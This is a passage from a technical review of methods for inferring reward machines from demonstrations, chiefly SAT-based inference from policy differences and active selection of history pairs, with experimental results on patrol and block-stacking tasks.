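Other methods start with more information about the task. Zhou and Li (2022), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, have a person write the reward machine's structure, then infer only its numerical values from a few demonstrations. *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) finds the sub-goals of a task by clustering video images of an expert at work. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, need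 labelled recordings but allow errors in them. They look for the shortest formula that fits at least one plausible correction of each recording, and they use neither a likelihood nor a model of the dynamics.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, found a more direct way to infer memory. Suppose a robot stands on the same tile on two occasions. On one it is dry and tends to go to the recharge tile, and on the other it has touched water and tends to go to a drying tile. Its position doesn't explain the difference, so its memory must. In symbols, for two histories $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ that end on the same tile $s$,

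$$\pi(a\mid s,\sigma)\ne\pi(a\mid s,\sigma')\ \text{ for some action }a\quad\Rightarrow\quad\sigma\text{ and }\sigma'\text{ lead to different machine states.}$$

Each such pair becomes a condition for a SAT solver, which searches for the smallest machine that satisfies every condition. This search uses no likelihood. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then fills in the rewards. The demonstrator is assumed to maximise reward plus entropy, which makes the best policy unique, so a difference in behaviour can't be an arbitrary choice between equally good actions.

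They also prove that a history of $|S|u^2$ steps is enough, where $|S|$ is the number of states in the world and $u$ is the maximum number in each machine. When the true machine and a candidate run side by side, there are at most $|S|u^2$ combinations of their states and the world's. A longer path must repeat a combination, and cutting out the loop doesn't change where the path ends, so any conflict between the two machines also appears on a path within this limit. For a robot that patrols four rooms in order on a 16-tile grid, the limit is 256 steps. In the experiment, six were enough, and the solver found the true machine in less than a second.

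The method did less well on a block-stacking task, in which the robot had to reach one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. After either success or failure, the robot acted at random, because nothing it did could change its reward any more. The two endings therefore looked the same, and with four states allowed, more than 1,000 machines fitted its behavior. Because the method prefers small machines, it chose one with three states that doesn't distinguish success from failure.

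That method still needs to be told what each tile represents. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, remove this requirement and learn the grouping of tiles together with the machine. Listing every pair of histories soon becomes impractical, so they ask about selected pairs. The most useful pairs are those that half of the remaining candidates send to the same machine state and half to different ones, because a difference in the demonstrator's behaviour then eliminates half of the candidates. For the patrol task:

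| | All pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 steps | 13 steps |
| Pairs showing different behaviour | 414 million | 0.29 million |
| Memory for those pairs | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Average total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

Both versions recovered the machine and the rooms exactly, except for the names of the states and labels. With 200 candidates compared at a time, 96.6 per cent of 30 trials had recovered them by step 13, while choosing pairs at random still left an average of 378 candidates.

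These results assume that the learner can query the demonstrator's exact action probabilities after any history. With real recordings, the learner would have to estimate these probabilities, and chance variation could be mistaken for a difference in memory. For tiles with known labels, the 2025 paper handles this with a solver that can violate some of the conditions at a penalty, and it includes a test on recordings of mice. The 2026 paper leaves the same step for unlabelled tiles to future work.
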